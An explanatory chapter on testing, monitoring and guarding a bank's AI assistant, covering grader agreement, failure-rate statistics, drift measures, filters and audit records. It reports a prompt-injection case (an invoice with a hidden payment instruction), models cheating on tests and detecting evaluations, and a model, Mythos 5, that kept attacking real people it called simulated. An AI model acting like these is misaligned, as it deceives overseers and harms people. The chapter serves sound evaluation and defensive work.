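Simple checks are best wherever they work. A program can compare a quoted fee with the price list or search a reply for a planted account number. To grade an action, the grader should look at the records rather than the reply, because an assistant may write "I have blocked your card" without having done so, or block the card and never mention it. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a separate check for each scenario to look for evidence such as a completed payment or a leaked value.

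Other failures have no such check, so a model grader has to judge, for example, whether a reply is insulting or amounts to investment advice. The grader receives the reply with written criteria, and often some graded examples, and returns a pass or fail with a reason. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lets customers add guidance that overrides the standard criteria. Its finance example passes a reply that names a fund and fails one that gives specific investment advice.

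Before trusting the grader, the bank should compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are bad, a grader that passes everything will match a careful human 99% of the time. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that passes everything would score 0.

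Recent studies find that, on clear criteria, model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 items, with two people labelling each item. The grader agreed with them in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) reached a similar result with two graders, three people and 80 samples. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

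*IndicSafe* (2026) checked a much larger set of 3,000 replies and found a lower average kappa of 0.64. It used four labels, including "ambiguous", and many of the disagreements were over borderline cases. The small studies may make the graders look slightly better than they are, but the number of labels and the difficulty of the cases probably explain much of the difference.

The results for financial advice are worse. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model graders the same replies in six languages. The graders were fairly consistent on replies about violence and similar harms, but much less so on replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped to automate decisions about people. One grader, Command-A, passed nearly everything, so it gave the same safety verdict across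 languages about 99% of the time. After correction for chance, its agreement with itself was only 0.09 on a scale like kappa's.

The six graders were small or older models. Current models may do better, but they would not settle every disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe because it applied a rule that a language model should not give such advice at all, which most of the other graders did not apply. The bank has to decide whether "you would save money with our other account" counts as a failure and write that decision into the grader's instructions.

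### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose the grader flags 6% of the replies in a large test. It has 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate. The 6% is a mixture of real failures that the grader caught and good replies that it wrongly flagged:

share flagged = recall × failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − failure rate)

Solving this for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

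For the bank, the corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. In a test of 10,000 replies, about 233 would be real failures. The grader would catch 210 of them and wrongly flag about 390 good replies, for a total of 600 flags. The uncorrected figure of 6% is more than twice the real rate. Other graders understate the rate. One with 50% recall and no false positives would report half the true rate.

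Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. Recall and the false positive rate are estimated from a calibration set, a batch of replies that both people and the grader have labelled. These estimates are uncertain too, and the paper gives a formula that accounts for this uncertainty in the final figure.

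For the bank, the uncertainty is large. If people label 200 good replies and the grader wrongly flags 4% of them, the real false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, and the true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. With 1,000 good replies, the range for the true failure rate narrows to roughly 1% to 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled replies of each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. Here that is the good replies, because they are so common that a small change in the false positive rate outweighs the real failures.

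If people labelled 1,000 random replies without using the grader and found 23 failures, the range would be narrower, at about 1.4% to 3.3%. Lee and colleagues also find that human labels alone sometimes give a more reliable estimate. When failures are this rare, the grader is more useful for finding them. Staff can read all 600 flagged replies, confirm about 210 real failures and divide that number by the grader's 90% recall to estimate the total.

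The correction can also go badly wrong when the bank compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is 0.86 in the bank's example. The smaller the difference, the more the formula magnifies any error. The difference can vary between models, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. For one of Fiedler's graders, it was 0.64 on the first model's answers and 0.67 on the second's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Using one calibration for both models in biology gave a confident result that wrongly ranked the better model lower.

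Another method starts with the failure rate people find in a random sample of replies, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rate on the whole test and its flag rate on the sample. Fiedler found this method steadier than the simple correction when the grader was weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favours such methods, and reports that the simple correction could give ranges covering more than three-quarters of the scale. Lee and colleagues object that these methods become biased if the labelled sample differs from the test. The bank can avoid both problems by labelling a fresh random sample of replies from each version it plans to release.

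### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant answers 300 independent questions and people find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any test with no failures, dividing three by the number of cases closely approximates this 95% limit, so 3,000 cases without a failure would support a limit of 0.1%.

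At 10,000 replies a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong answers a week. That rate might be tolerable for badly worded explanations of fees, but not for leaks of account data. The bank would need about 300,000 test cases without a leak to show that leaks happen less than once in 100,000 replies. It is cheaper and safer to have the login system withhold account data until the customer has logged in, and to use the tests to check that this works.

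The calculation depends on a few conditions:

- The cases must be independent. Thirty questions reworded ten times each provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.
- The cases must come from the same mix of questions that customers will ask. Red-team attacks don't, so the share that succeeds is not a forecast of how often the assistant will fail in normal use. They show which failures are possible.
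- The grading must be right. If the grader catches only 90% of failures and flags nothing, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

The default number of tests can be far too small to show that a system rarely fails. Promptfoo generates five tests per plugin unless the user changes the number, although its strategies add variations of those tests. If five independent tests all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The default is fine for a quick check during development.

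A release threshold should state the failure rate the bank will accept, the confidence level it requires and the number of tests. The table shows three versions of the same threshold, a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass.

| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance that the good assistant passes |
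|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

The 300-case test blocks this good assistant nearly four times out of five. Small tests save labelling time, but they cause needless failures and reruns and tempt people to dispute the results. Each type of failure also needs its own threshold, because a single overall threshold can hide a serious problem, just as an average risk score can.

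### Repeating the run after each change

A test result applies only to the version of the system tested. Promptfoo lets engineers tag each run with an identifier for the code version, which helps when an auditor later asks what the bank tested. Engineers can also set the tests to run automatically whenever someone changes the code or the instructions. The supplier may change the model even when the bank changes nothing, so the bank should also run the tests on a schedule.

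Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide to another testing tool, recommends keeping every case that once caused a failure and running it again after each change. These cases form a regression suite, which shows whether an old fault has returned. A change to one fee might need only this suite and the questions about fees, while switching to a new language model requires running the full set and recalibrating the grader.

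Machine time costs far less than the time people spend on labelling and on reading failures. Across Zhou and colleagues' tests, the average run took between about one and just over two minutes, depending on the tool, and the cheapest tool used at most two cents' worth of model time per run. The human work is also the part of a test programme most likely to delay a release.

### How much the tools differ

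Two tools can give different results for the same assistant, and few independent studies compare them. In a good recent comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode and DeepTeam against ten real applications, including a banking assistant, with 46 attack scenarios and three attempts at each. They counted an attack as successful only when their own checks found evidence of the violation, regardless of what the tool reported.

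| Tool | Successful runs, out of 138 | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 46 | Share of the 18 scenarios where any tool succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 83% |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 83% |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 78% |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 67% |

No tool succeeded in 28 scenarios, and nobody knows how many of those applications were secure, so a success rate of 25% does not mean that the tools missed three-quarters of the weaknesses. The last column is closer to recall but overstates it, because it leaves out any weakness that all four tools missed.

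The tools mostly found the same things. All four succeeded in 12 of the 18 scenarios. In four others, only one tool succeeded, and only in one of its three runs. Chance could explain much of this difference between the tools. In the confidential memo scenario, Promptfoo failed in all three counted runs but succeeded in the separate run that Zhou and colleagues traced, possibly with different settings. Running one tool more often may therefore find as much as buying a second. The applications used fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates may not hold for newer agents.

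No tool succeeded against the banking assistant, but in one test an invoice contained a hidden instruction to pay somebody else, and the assistant chose the wrong payee. It then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended without a payment. The comparison did not count this as a violation, so the pass rate doesn't reflect it. A bank should still treat it as a serious warning, because a hurried customer might have pressed "confirm".

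### Why a good result can mislead

Test questions written by engineers tend to be short, correctly spelled and about one thing, whereas a real customer may ask three questions in one message, half in Polish, with the wrong name for the card. Generated questions have the same weakness if the tool is given little information about the application. Promptfoo accepts a description of the system's purpose, instructions for writing the tests and a choice of language, and the bank should use all three. Past call-centre questions, with personal details removed, are better than generated ones. After a small pilot, staff can add a random sample of real conversations and check whether the assistant fails more often on those than on the prepared cases.

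If the assistant fails 20 of 300 cases, the engineers will change its instructions until those 20 pass. The next score will be higher, but some of the gain may apply only to those 300 questions. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of cases that the engineers never see, use it only for release decisions and replace it regularly. Cases the assistant failed in the past belong in the regression suite and should not count towards the estimated failure rate. The model may also pass by taking shortcuts. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. Testers should therefore also read a sample of passing replies to see how the system passed.

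A team that expected a failure rate below 1% and measures 1.4% can easily persuade itself that 1.5% was always a reasonable threshold. Less visibly, it can loosen the grader's instructions, drop "unrealistic" cases or add tests until the rate falls below the threshold. Before the run starts, the bank should record the threshold, the number of cases, the grader's version and the rule for stopping, and somebody outside the project should hold that record. If the criteria were wrong, the bank can change them and grade both the old and new versions again. Managers may still release a system that missed its threshold, but they should sign the release as an exception and leave the threshold unchanged.

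**Models that recognise a test.** This is the hardest of the four problems to fix. UK AISI found in April 2026 that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model described the real people it was attacking as simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task in a simulation and changed the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it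 resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample. When the summary explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think its better behaviour may come partly from noticing more often that somebody might be evaluating it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results, and assessed it only in a separate set of simulated scenarios.

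These were long hacking tasks with safeguards switched off, very different from answering questions about overdrafts. But an agent's actions may still differ from its answers, so asking the assistant whether it would block a card without permission is a poor test. The bank should give it a realistic task, with plausible names, ordinary account histories and working tools, and then check the card records. If the model's reasoning is available, staff can search it for remarks about being in a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

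Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model detected that the setting was artificial. If the assistant blocks the wrong card in a test, the bank should count a failure even if the assistant's reasoning includes a remark that the customer looks invented. Good behaviour from a model that has detected the test is less reliable evidence. The bank can allow for this by starting with a small group of customers and requiring the customer's confirmation in the card system itself, where the model can't skip it.

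## Monitoring systems in use and blocking failures

When the bank opens its assistant to a first group of customers, they ask questions that have no correct answers prepared in advance, including some about events after the tests. Monitoring has to find the few bad replies among thousands of good ones. A guardrail also has to recognise bad replies, but it must decide while the customer is waiting.

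### From a trace to a new test

Suppose the bank raises its overdraft fee on 1 March, but the old price list stays in the assistant's document store. Monitoring would catch the mistake like this:

1. The software stores a trace of every request.
2. It picks a sample, say 1,000 of the week's 10,000 replies.
3. A model grader scores the sample, and a person checks some of the scores.
4. The software compares the week's failure rate with that of a reference period, such as the first month after release.
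5. The rate is higher than chance would explain, so the software alerts the assistant's owner by name.
6. The owner opens the failed traces, sees that they all retrieved the old price list, and deletes it.
7. The engineers add questions about the new fee to the regression suite.

Step 6 only works if the trace shows which document the assistant retrieved. According to Bandara and colleagues, a trace also records which program called the model, whether the software removed personal data before storage, whether the output has been scored, and what the request cost. Vendors of products for agents promise more. Lagonsin (2026), in *Airrived launches observability for enterprise AI agents*, describes one that shows who owns an agent, what it may do, which data it touched and whether a person must approve a step, though these are the vendor's claims at launch. Whiting notes that Arize AX bases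 its traces on OpenTelemetry, an open standard. An open standard is worth asking for because it makes switching products easier later.

The assistant's trace may still not show everything that happened. If the card system keeps its own log and doesn't store the assistant's request number, the owner can't tell whether the assistant or a call-centre worker blocked a card. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists scattered logs among the problems with monitoring, along with privacy. The report, published by the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts. Customers type account numbers and sometimes much more into a chat window, so the bank should remove what it can before storing a trace, limit who may read it and delete it on a schedule. Removing more data does make some failures harder to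 investigate.

The alert in step 5 needs a threshold. If 1% of replies normally fail, a weekly sample of 1,000 will contain ten failures on average, but the count will vary. Assuming the grading is right, an alert at 18 failures would give a false alarm about once in 70 weeks and would catch a doubling of the failure rate in about 70% of weeks. An alert at 15 would catch the doubling in about 90% of weeks but would give a false alarm about once in 12 weeks. For a fault that gives customers wrong prices, the lower threshold is probably better.

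Rarer failures hardly appear in a random sample. The bank can instead read more of the suspicious traces, for instance half of those a filter flagged and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total, it then counts each failure in the first group twice and each in the second 100 times. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines this kind of sampling with labels from a language model. Its daily estimates are still very uncertain when violations are rare, and one of its remedies is to pool the results by week.

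Participants in the NIST workshops also found it unclear what people should do once the software detected an anomaly. The bank should write down who receives each alert, how quickly that person must respond, and what they may do without asking, such as switching off the card-blocking tool or going back to the previous version. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common these problems are. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly observes, also without a count, that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of outputs in production beyond error rates and delay.

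### Measuring drift

For a tabular model, one whose inputs are fixed columns such as income and age, the usual measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI). The software sorts the values of one column into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now, *a*, with the share in the reference period, *e*:

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose the applicants scored by the bank's credit model used to be 80% employees and 20% self-employed, and are now 60% employees and 40% self-employed.

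- Employees: (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = 0.058
- Self-employed: (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = 0.139

The total is about 0.20. Both terms are positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives the customary reading of the PSI: below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2. If the share of employees fell one more point, to 59%, the PSI would be 0.21, which is significant under *Metric Hub*'s rule but moderate under the customary one.

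Neither rule has a statistical basis, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of cases and bins. If there is no drift, PSI × nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With 200 applicants in each period and 20 bins, the average PSI without drift is 0.19. The bank would need a threshold of about 0.30 to keep false alarms to 5%.

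Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 applicants in each period, a shift from 80/20 to 78/22 is very unlikely to be chance, even though its PSI is only 0.0024. A statistical test can detect the shift, but someone who knows the credit business has to decide whether it matters.

Users can easily make two more mistakes when setting thresholds. They may treat the reference shares as exact, although these also come from a sample. Ba calculates that with five bins and samples of equal size, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. Users may also ignore the number of columns monitored. Testing a hundred columns at the 5% level will produce about five false alarms per run unless the software corrects for the number of tests.

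Small bins also cause problems. A bin that grows from 1% to 8% of cases adds 0.15 to the PSI by itself. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in only one of the two periods. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that has an upper limit and works with empty bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that this stability makes the divergence less sensitive to real shifts.

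### Drift in a language model

The PSI works for credit scoring because the columns stay the same and the bank eventually learns who repaid. A customer's message to the assistant has no columns, and there may never be a recorded right answer. Frontier rightly warns that credit-scoring models still need drift monitoring, and that a product built only for agents can't replace it.

A shift in the questions is also a poor guide to the quality of the answers. If the supplier replaces the model and the answers get worse, the PSI will stay near zero because customers will go on asking the same things. In the week of a fee change, the questions will shift sharply even if every answer is right. The bank therefore needs several signals.

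| Signal | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on each topic | New needs among customers | Doesn't show whether the answers are right |
| Graded sample of replies | Falling quality | The grader makes mistakes and may itself change |
| Fixed test questions, run every day | A change made by the supplier | Covers only known questions |
| Repeated questions, requests for a person, complaints | Failures that nobody thought to grade | Many unhappy customers simply leave |

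The PSI is still useful for the first of these signals, provided the topics are fixed in advance. Whiting describes a Braintrust feature that automatically groups traces by recurring patterns, which could reveal a new kind of question before anyone has defined a category for it. These automatic groups work poorly as PSI bins if their boundaries change from week to week.

Pop-up surveys are a weak source for the last signal. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore them, or that only unhappy people would answer.

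Quality can also appear to fall because a supplier has updated the model that does the grading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* therefore recommends keeping to one version where possible and checking every new version against examples with trusted labels. Without that check, the bank might spend a week looking for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed.

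These methods are less settled than drift tests for tabular data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, concludes that language models need monitoring of their own and that existing products don't fully meet practitioners' needs.

### Guardrails on inputs and outputs

An alert comes after the customer has read the reply, but a guardrail can act earlier, at one of three points. An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it, which saves the cost of a reply but can't catch a wrong answer to a harmless question. An output filter checks the reply, either by holding back the text until it is complete or by checking it as it appears, which may mean cutting it off mid-sentence. An action filter checks what an agent is about to do.

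The filter may be a simple rule, such as a search for account numbers, or a model trained to recognise harmful text. Rules are fast and predictable. Models cover more, but they are slower and more often make unpredictable mistakes.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast filter of its own, puts the network delay of cloud moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds and the target for real-time use at under 100. Faster models can be much less accurate. In the tests reported in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds and let through 99–100% of legitimate requests. A smaller model took 81 milliseconds, a saving users would not notice, but let through only 49–67%.

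The broadest recent comparison of filter accuracy is *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 filter models made by others. On customers' prompts, the best-balanced filter was PolyGuard-8B, which missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Replies were harder to classify. Three large language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so some of the filters' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

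Narrower tests give very different figures. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put two small filters in front of models that answer medical questions. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared filters on 3,000 random prompts from real Polish users. They make one of the filters, so the comparison is not independent, but random real prompts are much closer to what a bank would see than benchmark prompts are. *PGuard* (2026) also reports its own product's results on real harmless traffic.

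| Study | Filter | Material | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Replies | 89.4% | 14.8% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical questions | Over 98% | 6.4% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | ShieldGemma 2B | Medical questions | Over 98% | 1.3% |
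| Wróbel and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | Random Polish prompts | Not measured | 9.3% |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Bielik Guard 0.1B | Random Polish prompts | Not measured | 0.6% |
| *PGuard* | PGuard, several versions | Real harmless queries | Does not apply | 3.7–5.1% |

The same product can perform very differently from one test to another. ShieldGemma did well on medical questions, but in Wu and colleagues' comparison it wrongly flagged so much safe text that they called the over-refusal severe. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to the PolyGuard filter, the small version of ShieldGemma caught none of the cases that broke the EU's data protection rules, while the best filter caught about 75%. Google designed ShieldGemma to catch sexual, dangerous, hateful and harassing content, not data protection violations.

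A general-purpose filter is unlikely to cover the bank's rule that its assistant must not discuss a balance before the customer logs in. The bank should therefore test any filter it is considering on a few thousand of its own conversations, labelled by its own staff, before it looks at published scores. Determined attackers can get past these filters, which is another reason to keep the login check in the login system.

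A customer whose message is blocked also needs another way to get help. Wróbel and colleagues designed their filter so that it can answer a message about self-harm with a crisis helpline instead of a refusal. If the bank's filter wrongly blocks a question about a stolen card, it should at least give the customer the emergency phone number.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful material makes up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic. In Wu and colleagues' test, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, and at that share about 93% of PolyGuard-8B's flags would be correct. If only 0.1% of prompts were unsafe, about 1% of its flags would be correct, assuming the same recall and false positive rate.

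Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is much better than most of the figures in the table.

- True alarms: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- Precision: 950 ÷ 10,940 = 8.7%

More than nine alarms in ten are false. As with the bank's guardrail, this is because harmless cases are far more common. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, while the filter is only 95 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. The same problem arises in other kinds of detection. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied language models that look for invented references in research papers and estimated that, if 2% of references were false, only 4%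 of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm and can read for six hours a day, the service needs 61 reviewers on duty every day, who would mostly read harmless messages. Raising the filter's alarm threshold reduces the work but lets more harm through. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible figures to show this trade-off.

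| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Harmful requests missed | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 50 | 61 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% | 200 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 86% | 400 | 4 |

Real filters show the same trade-off. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for crime in their smaller model, its false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its recall on a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts also fell, from 70% to 56%.

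A second check is often better than a higher threshold. Suppose a slower model grader rereads the 10,940 flagged requests, keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. About 900 true and 1,000 false alarms remain, enough work for 11 reviewers. Overall recall is still 90%, compared with 80% in the second row of the table. The slow model reads only about 1% of the traffic, so it adds little cost. The gain will be smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

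All this assumes that an alarm goes to a reviewer. If the filter blocks requests automatically, each of the 9,990 daily false alarms turns away a customer. It makes sense to block only requests with high scores, send those with middling scores to staff and record the rest. However, the scores aren't reliable probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of harm. In one of its examples, a model that seldom raised false alarms let through a statement excluding disabled children from public schools, apparently because the statement contained no slur. The bank should set each threshold from its own labelled examples.

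If the bank used the same filter as the large service and received the same share of harmful requests, its 10,000 requests a week would produce about 110 alarms, which would take less than four hours to read. A small deployer can therefore use a sensitive filter that would produce too many alarms for a large one to review.

Learning what the guardrail misses is much harder for the bank. The guardrail flagged 270 of 10,000 replies and caught 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Staff can find those 90 by reading the flagged replies, but to find the other ten they must read unflagged ones. If they read 200 of these and find no mistakes, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged replies could still be wrong. That would mean 146 missed failures and a recall of only 38%.

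After 15 weeks, the staff would have read 3,000 unflagged replies and found perhaps three mistakes, which would put recall between about 76% and 98%. A vendor that quotes a recall figure for a customer's live traffic should be able to show that someone checked unflagged replies in this way.

### Blocking an agent's actions

Checking the text isn't enough for an assistant that can block cards. Frontier points out that an agent with perfect logs can still spend the budget before anybody reads them. Access rights aren't enough on their own either. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, quotes the head of Traefik Labs, a software vendor, who says a credential can't establish whether an agent should take a particular action at a particular moment. The assistant's permission to block cards doesn't show that this customer asked it to block this one.

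Fixed rules can check much of that, such as whether the customer has logged in, whether the card belongs to the customer and whether the customer has confirmed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested such rules on a benchmark for agents that use tools. Without the rules, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records. With them, none of the calls that the rules prohibited went through. The agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without the rules. With the rules, they completed 70.9% if they were told why a call had failed, a drop that chance could explain, and 68.9% if the call was refused without a reason.

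An agent that learns what was wrong with a call can often correct it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail passes a call, blocks it or returns a correction. If the agent runs out of retries, a person receives an alert and the full history. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), 91.7% of the episodes in which one guardrail blocked a call still ended safely. But in 8.1% of harmless episodes, a stricter checklist never approved a call that the user had authorised, and nearly all of those episodes failed.

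Rules can't settle some questions, such as whether "I think I left my card in the taxi" is a request to block the card. A model has to judge these cases, and false positive rates are often high. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that its first design flagged 40.8% of harmless tasks and that improvements reduced this to 27.6%. Its slower second check took a median of 3.6 seconds per decision, which would add more than a minute to a task with 20 such decisions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that 43.6% of its false positives were harmless uses of sensitive tools, a category that would include card blocking.

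The most detailed figures from a product in wide use come from its vendor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage filter for a coding agent. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions that Anthropic's own staff had generated, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. The filter reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's arguments for an action can't affect the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

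The second stage also raised the filter's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The filter did much worse in an outside test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. This is a second-hand account of 253 actions from scenarios that varied how risky and far-reaching a task was, so the 81% figure does not predict the miss rate in ordinary work. But the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for a buyer to test with its own ambiguous requests.

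Having a person approve each action, which many organisations would prefer, was less effective than an automated filter in one experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the filter stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

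Anthropic ran this study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so careful staff would probably do better. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it is consistent with real users approving 97% of requests. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

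The bank should therefore limit how often it asks people to approve an action. An employee who sees "Block the card ending 4417?" 300 times a day is unlikely to read it, while a customer who sees it once a year probably will. Fixed rules and the customer's own confirmation can handle card blocks, which leaves staff free to examine the rare actions that are costly and hard to undo, such as closing an account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

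## Producing documentation and evidence for auditors

After a few months of using its assistant, the bank has thousands of records, including test runs, approvals, blocked replies and traces. An auditor will read very few of them, but has to know who made each one, when, and which version of the system it describes. According to Yang and colleagues, most regulatory audits of AI rely on documentation as their main evidence.

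### What to record, and for whom

| Record | What it contains | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Purpose, intended users, data, test results, known limits | Engineers, buyers, regulators |
| Risk assessment | Possible harms, the risk tier and the reasons for it | Compliance staff, regulators |
| Test results | Cases, threshold, grader version, system version, failures | Approvers, certification auditors |
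| Approval | Who decided, on what evidence, with what conditions | Internal audit, the board |
| Incident record | What happened, whom it affected, the fix, who was told | Regulators, insurers |

Model cards began as short, standard descriptions of machine learning models, often compared to nutrition labels. Compliance work needs more detail. Yang and colleagues designed a card with 23 sections, including out-of-scope uses, misuse scenarios, human oversight and current legal status. The bank's supplier probably publishes a model card for its language model, but that document can't cover the assistant's ability to block a customer's bank card, so the bank has to write its own.

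EU law allows a provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, to conclude that a system on the law's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk. The provider must write down its assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps this requirement but simplifies the public registration of such systems. It also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. A provider whose platform exports only screenshots would be slow to answer such a request.

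### One piece of evidence, several frameworks

Three documents come up most often in vendors' material. The EU AI Act is a law. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Credo AI, OneTrust, LumeNova and OpenLayer list support for all three.

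A platform keeps a library of controls and links each control to the passages it relates to. Staff attach a piece of evidence to the control once, and the platform displays it under every linked passage, so they don't have to collect the same evidence three times.

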